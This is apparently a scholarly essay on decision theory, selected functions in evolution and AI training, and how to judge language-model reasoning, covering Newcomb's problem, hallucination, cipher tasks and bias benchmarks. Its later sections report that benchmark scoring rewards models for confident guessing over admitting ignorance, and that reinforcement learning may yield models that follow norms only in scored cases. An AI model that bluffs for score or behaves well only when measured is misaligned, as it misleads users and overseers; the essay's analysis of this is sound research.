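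People who fare better did not necessarily make a better choice, since whatever led them to make it may also have helped them in another way. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, imagines that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smokers would die younger than other people, and someone could ask them why they aren't healthy if they are so rational. But giving up cigarettes would not remove the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the gene, so smoking would give her no further evidence. That reply may handle the smoking case, but the argument from riches still needs more than a correlation between choices and winnings.

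The argument from riches also counts against evidential theorists. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has put a million dollars in one only if he expected the player, on seeing it, to leave the 1,000 dollars in the other. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an evidential theorist takes both boxes here, because she can see what they contain and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. A good predictor will foresee this, so she will usually find one box empty. Supporters of functional decision theory, a newer theory, would take one box in both versions. They choose the decision procedure that they would like every instance of themselves to follow, including the copy in the predictor's calculations. If riches are the test, they are the most rational of the three groups, but they have to leave behind 1,000 dollars that they can see and could take.

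Topper accepts a test of this kind. He thinks people ought to use whichever theory is most effective at maximising expected utility, and he built an evolutionary simulation in which the three theories compete. A causal theorist can accept the result of any such contest. She can agree that it is better to be the sort of person who takes one box, and even take a pill to become that sort of person before the predictor arrives, while still thinking that anyone who takes one box afterwards throws away 1,000 dollars.

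### What a learner would do

Learning by reward need not lead to the same choice as selection among lineages. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that come to prefer the actions with the highest estimated value. In the environments they studied, rewards depend on both the action and the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action.

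Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times and currently takes one box in 90 percent of rounds. The predictor knows this percentage but can't foresee the choice in a particular round, so he fills the closed box in a random 90 percent of rounds. Taking one box earns 900,000 dollars on average, and taking both earns 901,000. The learner's estimates will eventually reflect the difference, and it will take both boxes more often. When it takes one box in 50 percent of rounds, the averages are 500,000 and 501,000. At every percentage, taking both boxes earns 1,000 dollars more on average, so the learner ends up doing it every time and earning 1,000 dollars a round.

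This is an instance of a general result that Bell and colleagues proved. Any policy that a learner of this type settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the learner has that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because a learner that did so would gain by taking both. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so these learners can't settle on an optimal policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in the settings that Bell and colleagues studied, but in some cases a learner normally never settles on one and keeps changing its behaviour.

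The outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee. If he could predict each choice, including the learner's random experiments, the million would be there only when the learner took one box, and the same learner would come to take one box. The outcome also depends on whether actions or whole policies compete. The learner compares two actions while its policy stays nearly the same. If whole policies competed instead, and each left copies in proportion to its winnings, "always take one box" would earn a million dollars a round and replace "always take both".

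The later work by MacDermott and colleagues helps to explain the difference. To apply causal decision theory, an agent has to know what would happen if its action were assigned at random and the predictor could not foresee it. The learner's own experiments provide that information. To apply evidential decision theory, an agent only needs records of what similar agents chose and received. Such records would show that people who took one box were rich and people who took two were poor. Two selection histories in the same environment can therefore produce opposite choices, so we cannot tell which decision theory a procedure will resemble just from knowing that it was selected for its winnings.

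### Whose goals the choices serve

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha considers six ways in which adaptive behaviour and rational choice may diverge. Wilson, who reviewed the book, lists them as cooperation, fairness, trust, intransitive choice, risky choice and choice between present and future rewards. Okasha replies to each argument that they diverge, though according to Wilson he aims more to show how the debates could continue than to settle them.

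Biologists often describe evolution as if an agent were pursuing a goal, and Okasha distinguishes two ways of doing this. They may treat an evolved organism as the agent, as when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. Or they may treat natural selection as the agent, choosing among the available variants. He thinks the first is often justified but the second is often misleading, partly because no general theorem shows that selection maximises fitness.

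If we treat the lineage's survival as selection's goal, putting 75 percent of the nesting birds in the valley is an excellent decision. But an individual bird that wanted as many young as possible on average would always nest in the valley. A bird that chooses at random therefore helps achieve the first goal but makes a poor choice by the second.

Some theorists have tried to find a single goal that suits both by measuring a bird's success as its share of all the young born that year. Ten chicks are a smaller share in a year when every nest does well than in a year when most nests fail. Once 75 percent of the population nests in the valley, a bird can expect the same share in either place, so choosing at random does not lower its expected share. Okasha objects that a bird could act on this goal only by adjusting to how many others were taking the same risk, and he thinks it very unlikely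 that animals can do this. If he is right, the matching rule may be good for the lineage even if no bird chooses as a rational agent seeking a larger share would.

Okasha also requires "unity of purpose": an organism counts as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants fail this test. Their mitochondria carry a few genes of their own and pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen can spread even though the plant loses a way of reproducing. Okasha says that this male sterility is a goal of those genes and not of the plant.

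Wilson thinks this condition is too strict. People often have conflicting purposes and still count as agents, so unity seems to be a matter of degree. He adds that a biologist could equally say that the plant puts up with its mitochondria. Both points seem fair, but they make it harder to say whose goal a trait serves, and so harder to use the trait as evidence that selection favours irrational agents.

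The intransitive forager always gets the most food it can, so it is not such evidence. The helpers and the nesting birds do show that selection can favour choices that lower the individual's own expected number of young. Whether those choices are irrational depends on whether the animal aims to maximise that number, and it may have no goal beyond finding food or a dry nest.

In experiments where one of two lights comes on 75 percent of the time at random, many people predict that light in about 75 percent of rounds. Brennan and Lo think their model may explain this habit, known as probability matching. People may simply be looking for a pattern, but suppose that Brennan and Lo are right and the habit spread because it once saved lineages from extinction. A player who receives 1 euro for each correct prediction will earn an average of 62.50 euros in 100 rounds by matching, and 75 euros by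 always choosing the more frequent light. If she is playing for the money, her ancestors' survival gives her no reason to accept the smaller sum.

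## What training selects for in AI systems, and whether it gives them functions

Suppose the player who predicts the lights has to state a probability for each light instead of naming one, and she loses −log p points a round, where p is the probability she gave to the light that came on. If one light comes on 75 percent of the time and she gives it 75 percent, she loses 0.56 points a round on average. She loses 0.69 if she gives it 50 percent and 0.79 if she gives it 95 percent, because she then loses about 3 points whenever the other light comes on.

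Pretraining penalises a language model in the same way for each piece of text. If something happens with probability q and the stated probability is p, the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p equals q. A model therefore gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the true ones, and this also holds with thousands of possible next pieces instead of two. Other penalties can make exaggeration the better strategy. If the player lost 1 − p points a round, she would lose 0.375 on average by stating 75 percent but only 0.25 by stating 100 percent.

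### An ideal predictor and a fair coin

Training text comes from many sources, and a good predictor has to use the text so far to work out what kind of source it comes from. Suppose the text consists of unlabeled records of coin tosses, half from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and half from one that does so 10 percent of the time. Of 1,000 records, 500 begin with a head, 450 from the first coin and 50 from the second. Another head follows in 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, or 410 of the 500 in total. After one head, the forecast with the lowest penalty is therefore a 0.82 probability of another.

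Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise probabilities given new evidence, gives the same number. The two coins start out equally likely. A head is nine times as likely from the first coin, so after one head the odds are nine to one that the record comes from that coin. The chance of another head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On any mixture of sources, a predictor with the lowest possible average penalty gives the same forecasts as Bayes' rule. The predictor need not contain anything like a thought about coins. In this case, it could be a table with one forecast for each surplus of heads over tails.

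If the same predictor receives a record from a fair coin, its forecast after one head is still 0.82, although the right forecast is 0.5. More tosses don't help. After 54 heads and 46 tails, most people would suspect that the coin was fair, but the predictor's forecast is 0.9. Its forecasts allow only for the two training coins, and the surplus of eight heads makes the first coin 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely as the second. If even one training record in 1,000 had come from a fair coin, the ideal forecast after these 100 tosses would have been almost exactly 0.5. The predictor is therefore optimal only relative to its training distribution, which determines the possibilities it allows for and their initial probabilities.

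With ordinary text, pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next piece of text, not for whatever the text describes. Suppose that 60 percent of documents that discuss how much of their brains people use repeat the myth that it is only a tenth. An ideal predictor would give the myth a probability of about 60 percent in such a document. It would give more if the earlier pages resembled a self-help book, and less if they resembled a neurology textbook.

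### Tests on real models

Real networks are limited in size and training, so researchers have to test whether they update as an ideal predictor would. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Behave Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models' initial probabilities were skewed, but their forecasts broadly followed Bayes' rule as the tosses accumulated. The errors came mostly from the initial probabilities rather than the updating, as one would expect if those probabilities reflect the training text.

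Other results are less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied checks to language models that any predictor following Bayes' rule must pass, and found violations. The two training coins can illustrate this kind of check. If a predictor invents a toss using its own forecast and adds it to the record, its next forecast should be the same on average, because an invented toss is not evidence about the coin. After one real head, the ideal forecast of heads is 0.82. After a further invented toss, the forecast becomes 0.89 if the toss was a head and 0.5 if it was a tail. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5, which is again 0.82.

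In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task closer to everyday use, inferring a person's flight preferences over several rounds of choices. As the evidence grew, the models' predictions improved less than Bayes' rule requires, and less than people's did. Training the models further to imitate the answers of an ideal Bayesian predictor improved their performance on this task and on others not included in that training.

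Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the scores may be out of date. But the contrast between coins and flights makes sense, because a coin has one hidden quantity and a traveller has several, and books and web pages probably contain few records of one person choosing flights round after round. The derivation guarantees Bayesian forecasts only for an ideal predictor on its training distribution. It doesn't establish how closely a real network will approximate them on an unusual task.

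We also can't tell from forecasts alone whether a network keeps track of the hidden source or relies on something more like the table. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network was given lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", but not the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. This program was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different board, the network's predictions changed to fit that board. The network did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training.

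This is good evidence that training for prediction can produce a part that keeps track of something that is never explicit in the data. It is less certain how well such parts work in general. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can do well on the usual tests while their internal representations of a game or a street map vary in coherence.

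### Whether training confers functions

Part of the Othello network tracks the board, but tracking it may not be that part's *function*. A thing's selected function is the effect for which its predecessors were kept or copied, so the history view can apply to an AI system only if training keeps or copies things in the right way.

Goldstein and Levinstein think training gives AI systems functions. Biological traits that raise fitness tend to persist, and so do settings of a network's adjustable numbers that reduce its errors. On their view, a setting's function is whatever it did to reduce those errors. This account also makes sense of malfunction. If a damaged file made the Othello network misplace a piece on its internal board, it would be natural to say that the part representing the board was malfunctioning, and the training history would explain why.

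They note that natural selection works on random mutations, while training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. They don't think this difference matters, since both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right that randomness doesn't matter, because a farmer who chose every mating in his herd would still be selecting cows for their milk.

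A more serious difference is that the farmer has many cows, while training adjusts a single network. Take a network with one adjustable number, w, and an error of (w − 0.7)². If w is 0.2, the error is 0.25 and its slope is −1. The algorithm increases w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 0.3, and the error falls to 0.16. In a population, some individuals might already have had the value 0.3 and left more offspring than those with 0.2. In training, no network had the value 0.3 before the adjustment, so the change can't be explained by that value having lowered the error in the past. The algorithm increased w because it calculated that a small increase would lower the error.

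Millikan's definition requires earlier items that actually produced the effect, so a single adjustment doesn't satisfy it. A long series of adjustments comes closer. The algorithm replaces each value of w until w reaches 0.7, where the slope is zero and the value stops changing. That final value persists because of its effect on the error. This arguably meets Garson's broader definition, on which a trait can gain a function by persisting where its competitors did not, although these competitors existed one at a time.

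A trained network could also have what Millikan calls a derived function, which it gets from the function of whatever produced it. Engineers designed the training algorithm to produce networks that predict text. If that is the algorithm's function, a network it produces has the derived function of predicting text, just as an entirely new kind of can opener has the function of opening cans. This doesn't require variants to compete. But the function then comes from the engineers' purpose, and training only passes it on.

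The comparison with evolution is closer for reinforcement learning, where a model's higher-scoring answers become more likely at the expense of the others. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that the mathematics is similar. Suppose two ways of answering a question start out equally likely, and one succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by its success rate and then rescales the two to add up to 1, the better answer rises from 50 percent to 67 and then to 80. The same figures describe a population in which two equally common types leave offspring in the ratio of 80 to 40. Grzankowski and colleagues extend the comparison to the prediction of text, where it fits less well. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts all the model's probabilities at once, so the model doesn't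 choose a word and then succeed or fail.

Whichever argument we prefer, we can reasonably conclude that training gives networks functions in some broad sense, though it is harder to say what those functions are.

### Predicting text and tracking the world

A procedure can have the function of producing true beliefs only if some of the agent's internal states can be true or false. Philosophers who study how states come to be about things often appeal to functions, an approach called teleosemantics. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why by comparing smoke with certain cells in the brain's visual system. Smoke carries information about fire but is never mistaken about it. The cells carry information about edges in the scene, and they can be mistaken because selection kept them for detecting edges. A cell that fires when no edge is present has misrepresented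 the scene.

For a language model, the corresponding question is whether training kept any of its states because they track things in the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin's 2021 argument that pretraining can't do this, because the task concerns only the relations between words. Butlin has since changed his position, but Grindrod agrees with the earlier one and reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière have some sympathy with it. Richer training data might not make a difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives. That network would still be predicting data that other creatures had gathered by interacting with the world.

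Grindrod supports the claim with a thought experiment. A network trained on texts in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably become just as good at predicting the next word. So skill at prediction doesn't show that a network has a function concerning the world.

This is true, but a defender of selected functions can accept it. Functions depend on history, so two equally skilled networks may have different ones. If a network learned from texts about real rivers and towns, facts about them helped to cause the patterns it learned. No such facts helped to cause the patterns learned from the artificial language. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be a means of predicting words, since representing some physics would help a network to predict a physics textbook. If so, a part of the network would have a series of functions, as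 an eye does. It would track how bodies fall, which would help to predict the text, which would reduce the error.

It is hard to show that the part tracks falling bodies and not merely what people write about them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, addresses this by comparing language models with rats. Some cells in a rat's brain respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity resembles a map of the rat's surroundings. Models of route planning suggest that rats use this resemblance to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the resemblance helps to explain the rat's success, and Williams thinks a resemblance must do this to count as representing anything.

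Researchers have also found resemblances of this sort in language models. In three models trained on text, words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, though the resemblance between the activity and the colours was modest. But people also write about similar colours in similar ways. The activity might resemble the colours only because it resembles how people use colour words, and that second resemblance might be what explains the models' success. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text represent the world, but he doesn't think finding a resemblance is enough to show that they do.

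Suppose most documents that mention a certain small town place it on the wrong bank of a river because they copied an old map. Pretraining on these documents penalises a network for predicting the correct bank and rewards it for predicting the wrong one, because the error is measured against the text, not the town. Where documents are accurate, a part of the network that tracked towns would have received the same adjustments as a part that tracked what people write about towns, so the two can't be distinguished by their training history. Biologists face a similar problem with toads, whose nervous systems respond to small, dark, moving things that are usually, but not always, food.

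A toad that snaps at the wrong thing goes hungry, regardless of what people have written about flies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects along these lines to comparing language models with animals. Function-based theories became credible by explaining creatures without language, which selection had shaped for activities such as feeding and fleeing. He argues that the theories lose their explanatory force when the selected ability is producing adequate language. His objection seems strong for models that have only been pretrained, but it would not apply to a robot that training had rewarded for finding its way to a charger.

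Coelho Mollo and Millière look for functions concerning the world in other features of language models. According to Grindrod, they suggest three:

- Developers may ask people whether a model's answers are true and then train it to give more answers of the kind people mark as true.
- A user may include a worked example in a request, which gives the model a standard of correctness beyond the likely next word.
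- The training text may contain so many records of some activity that the model can infer its rules, as GPT-4 did for noughts and crosses.

The worked example is the least convincing of these because it doesn't change the network's weights, so nothing in the network is kept or changed because it succeeded at the new task. At most, pretraining selected a general ability to learn tasks from examples, and the network's function in the new task derives from that ability. Training on human judgements of truth is more promising, but only to the extent that the judges are right. If they trust the old map, this training will also reward the network for putting the town on the wrong bank.

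Grindrod also finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like training on human feedback could determine whether a model's states are about the world. GPT-3, released in 2020, was impressive before any such training, and on a number of language tasks it did better than earlier models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further for more specific purposes. But a small change can make a large difference to what something is for. A locksmith's last few cuts remove little metal, but they turn a blank into the key to a particular door. Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since the models Grindrod discusses.

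Grindrod argues that the words a language model produces can take their meaning from the existing language that the model draws on, even if none of its internal states represents anything. If he is right, a true and well-expressed answer is not in itself evidence that the procedure that produced it has the function of reaching the truth.

### Functions that change and conflict

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that even if a model begins as a predictor of text, it needn't remain only that. On their view, a thing gains a new function when people use it in a new way and it is then redesigned for that use, but the use alone isn't enough. Play-Doh, for example, was originally a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and produced moulds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many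 people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues know of no good evidence that the company changed the main product to suit that use, so they conclude that it is still only a water displacer.

Language models are like Play-Doh in this respect, because developers train them further for tasks such as answering questions and giving advice. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that text prediction explains little. Of two systems that both predict text, one may give correct answers about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and the other about how to whisk an egg, and explaining this difference requires mentioning what each system was for.

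The same argument creates a problem, because each stage of training can add a function and the functions may conflict. Suppose 70 percent of the web pages relevant to a medical question give a popular but wrong answer. An ideal predictor of those pages would give that answer 70 percent of the time. Developers then have people rate the model's answers, and 60 percent of the raters approve only of the popular answer, while the rest approve only of the correct one. Giving the popular answer 70 percent of the time gets 54 approvals per 100 ratings, but always giving it gets 60, so the ratings favour the second policy. In a third stage, a program gives credit only for the correct answer, using a key written by doctors. The finished model is then used in a clinic, where patients want to know what will make them better.

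If the model gives the popular answer, it has done what the first two stages rewarded and failed to do what the third rewarded. On the history view, a procedure is rational because of what it was selected to do, but here three selection processes acted on one procedure and had different effects. One could judge the procedure by the latest stage, as in the case of Play-Doh, or by the stage that contributed most to the model's abilities, as Grindrod's doubt about marginal procedures might suggest. Neither rule follows from the definition of a selected function. A defender of the history view could also say that the procedure has all these functions at once, as many biological traits do, but then the history supports several verdicts and gives no way to choose among them.

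The final stage of training may also leave much of the network unchanged. If the test against the doctors' key included no questions about rashes, a habit of giving popular answers about rashes would survive only because it never affected the score. Elliott Sober describes a toy sieve that lets only small balls reach the bottom. All the small balls happen to be green, so the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. The final stage may likewise leave the habit in place without selecting it for anything, and the habit then keeps whatever function the earlier stages gave it.

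It can be unclear what even a single stage of training selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set, getting all of those right but doing badly on new ones. Much later it acquired a general method of adding and got the new sums right too. Since the memorised answers and the general method both gave correct results on the training sums, success on those sums could not distinguish between them.

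Norms of conduct raise the same difficulty. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning fits a model to a finite record of scored applications of a norm rather than to the norm itself. Models that behave identically in the scored cases receive identical scores, even if one would always follow the norm and another would break it in unscored cases.

### Functions from people's intentions

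One response to these conflicts is to look for a system's functions outside its training. The 2026 conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that they come partly from people's intentions. On this proposal, a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever task it was trained on.

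One objection is that nobody has intentions about the inner parts of a network, because nobody designed them individually. According to the abstract, Hurshman made this argument in 2024. He argues that the components have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Forming plates is the minerals' function because that is how they contribute to this purpose. Similarly, a component of a network has a function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for, even if nobody knows the component exists. If it stops contributing, it is malfunctioning.

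Selected functions also allow for malfunction, so the abstract's main argument for preferring deployment functions is instead about the needs of researchers who study the insides of AI systems. These researchers mostly want to predict and fix failures, so they need to know how each part affects the work that people now want done, which may differ from what training rewarded. For the clinic's technicians, a component that reliably produces the popular answer is a fault, even if it does exactly what the ratings selected it to do.

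For this purpose the proposal seems better than selected functions. It also covers systems that have no history, since a copy of the network that arose by chance, like Swampman, would acquire functions as soon as somebody used it. But it conflicts with what Grzankowski and colleagues say about WD-40. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, so if the definition also applied to ordinary products, lubricating would be one of WD-40's functions. A defender of the proposal can accept this, and it seems harmless for a can of oil.

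Functions can still conflict if they come from people's intentions. The company that deploys a chatbot may want to keep people talking, the engineers may want it to be accurate, and a user may want to hear that he is right. A swindler may use the same chatbot to write convincing lies. If any of these people's intentions is enough to create a function, a component that makes false statements sound plausible is working properly for the swindler and failing everyone else. Counting only the designers' intentions, or only legitimate ones, requires a reason to prefer some people's purposes to others', and neither training nor use supplies one.

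The abstract offers deployment functions as a theory of what a network's states represent, but they would be a poor definition of good reasoning. A father might set up a chess program to lose to his daughter without making it obvious. When the program leaves its queen undefended, it does what he deployed it to do, but the move is still a blunder by the standards of chess.

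## How to judge the reasoning of a trained AI system

A chess coach would mark the undefended queen as a mistake, whatever the father wanted. People who test language models also have to choose a standard, but unlike chess, answering questions in general has no rule book. What training rewarded, what the user wants and what the test measures can differ, so the verdict may depend on which one the tester uses.

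### Guessing in an exam

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it had been told to answer only if it knew. Three popular chatbots were also asked for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

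Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work one out from other facts. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. They estimated that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They reasoned that when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear.

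The 2025 paper generalises this by comparing writing answers with the easier task of sorting them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and let the model sort them by calling a statement valid whenever it gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of possible valid statements, E is the number of possible false ones, and δ measures the error in the model's probabilities at the cut-off. For one person's birthday, V/E is about 1/364. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of statements and δ is 0.02, at least 17 percent of what it writes will be false. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless at predicting text.

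Developers could train the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how tests are scored. On most tests, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing never lowers the score. Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 70 questions out of 100. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets one in five of those right, and scores 76 while giving 24 wrong answers.

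Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in every question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The model that guesses now scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the one that admits ignorance still scores 70. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. The threshold has to be in the question, because a student who doesn't know the penalty can't tell when a guess is worth making.

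Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks, which developers use to compare models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Such marking rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, but this doesn't show that it causes models to bluff. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once with credit for "I don't know" and once without, and comparing the results. Benchmark scores are also not the reward used in training, although developers know what scores well and can train their models accordingly.

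*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a later explanation that would hold however answers were marked. It proposes that a model carries over from pretraining how often each name or other "key" occurs, and how often each task occurs with it. Multiplying the two frequencies gives the model's starting preference for each pair. Suppose a prompt states that an obscure surgeon performed an operation while a famous one watched. If the famous name appears with operations far more often in the training text, the model may give that name when asked who operated. This would be a failure to use the evidence in the prompt rather than a bluff, because the model would have high confidence in its answer.

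The three views can largely agree about the bluffing model during the exam. A student who leaves no blanks isn't confused about what she knows, so even a defender of independent standards can call her policy sensible. The views disagree when the same model is used in a clinic, where a wrong dose does more harm than no answer. On the performance view, the policy that was rational in the exam is now irrational. On the simple history view, it is still rational, because a policy keeps its selected function when the surroundings change. A defender of the history view can appeal instead to pretraining, which rewarded accurate probabilities, but then two stages of training have given the model conflicting functions.

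On the independent-standard view, the fault in the clinic may lie in what the model asserts rather than in how it reasons. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals inside networks indicating whether an answer is likely to be correct. A model with a sound estimate of its chances of being right still misleads if it states the answer as if it were certain. A tester can look for the difference between a bad estimate and a misleading assertion by setting several confidence thresholds and checking whether the model withholds the answers it should at each. A model that withholds nothing when each mistake loses 9 points either has no usable estimate or isn't using it.

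### Likely answers to a cipher

Testers had already seen frequency override evidence in a much simpler task. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues borrow from cognitive science the method of understanding a system through the problems it developed to solve. In their example from biology, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and remember places better than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored food. Someone who knew only how the two birds live could have predicted this difference. By the same reasoning, the researchers expected a language model trained to predict internet text to do worse on rare tasks, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

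A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and a person who can undo one shift can undo any other. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it was given a remark about planning encoded with a shift of twelve, it returned a fluent sentence about the apocalypse instead. It put a reversed list of words back in order 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 percent when it wasn't. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when the numbers were 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

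McCoy and colleagues explain the pull of likely text with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

If a system applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except one, so it makes no difference how common that answer is. If a network has learned the cipher only roughly, the factor is above zero for several answers. Suppose it is four times as large for the right answer as for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is ten times as common in ordinary text. The wrong answer is then 2.5 times as probable as the right one. The paper claims only that such cases are harder for language models, not that the models can't solve them.

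Later models have scored much higher than this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters. The difference returned on harder tests, such as sorting a list of words that all began with the same letter. On shift ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely answers to 47 percent for the least likely. The model also tended to write more intermediate text before giving an unlikely answer.

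Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on decoding English and nonsense words written in a Caesar cipher. With a shift of three, the most common in web text of the shifts they tried, it decoded all of the English texts and 28 percent of the nonsense ones. With a shift of nine, it decoded 68 percent and 32 percent. When asked to write out a table of which letter stands for which before answering, it nearly always produced one in a usable form, and every usable table was correct. Yet with nonsense words and a shift of three, only 6 percent of its final answers were right.

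The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have memorised the coded forms of common words. The result fits the Bayesian explanation equally well, because nonsense is also unlikely text. Each figure is also based on only 25 texts.

Current chatbots can read an easy cipher. Invent with Python (2026), a programming site, gave several of them a message encoded by shifting each letter thirteen places. The message asked them to address the writer by name. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 replied with the right name after 7 seconds, and a DeepSeek model did so after 21. But the test used only one ordinary message, in a cipher that internet forums often use to hide spoilers. Older models also did best with common ciphers and ordinary messages, so the test can't show whether current models still do worse when the correct answer is unlikely.

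*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides better evidence that frequency in training makes a difference. The researchers planted examples of a special task in the training text and controlled how often they appeared, which makes the result more reliable than a comparison of tasks that happen to be common or rare. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. The same text can therefore leave a weakness in a small model but not in a large one, so a tester can't identify a model's weaknesses from its training text alone.

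GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is a mistake on any of the three views, including the history view. When a training document gives a coded message followed by its solution, training penalizes a model least for predicting the true solution, so the wrong decoding is also a failure to predict text. Knowing the model's origin helps to predict this mistake but doesn't make the decoding correct.

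The disagreement is about the procedure. Under Bayes' rule, an agent should rely on what is common when the evidence is unclear, and on the performance view that may be good enough for someone who decodes ordinary messages. If 95 percent of her messages are likely sentences, GPT-4 would get about 49 percent right, and she might find no better method that is equally quick. For someone who decodes passwords, it would get about 13 percent right. A defender of independent standards can object that the evidence was never unclear, because the prompt gave the decoding rule and the model could have applied it one letter at a time. This objection is hard to answer because GPT-4o produced correct tables, so it had already written down everything it needed.

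### Tests written for people

If a person decodes a message with a shift of thirteen letters, we assume she could also decode one with a shift of twelve. McCoy and colleagues conclude that testers shouldn't evaluate language models as if they were human. Many benchmarks of rationality still take their questions and marking schemes from human psychology.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 45 models for eight biases known from research on people. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios designed to bring out these biases, varied the wording automatically, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. The average share of biased responses ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent across models. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detail in the prompt reduced one bias by up to 14.9 percent but increased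 another, the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character, by up to 8.8 percent. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the marking scheme is now of more interest than the scores.

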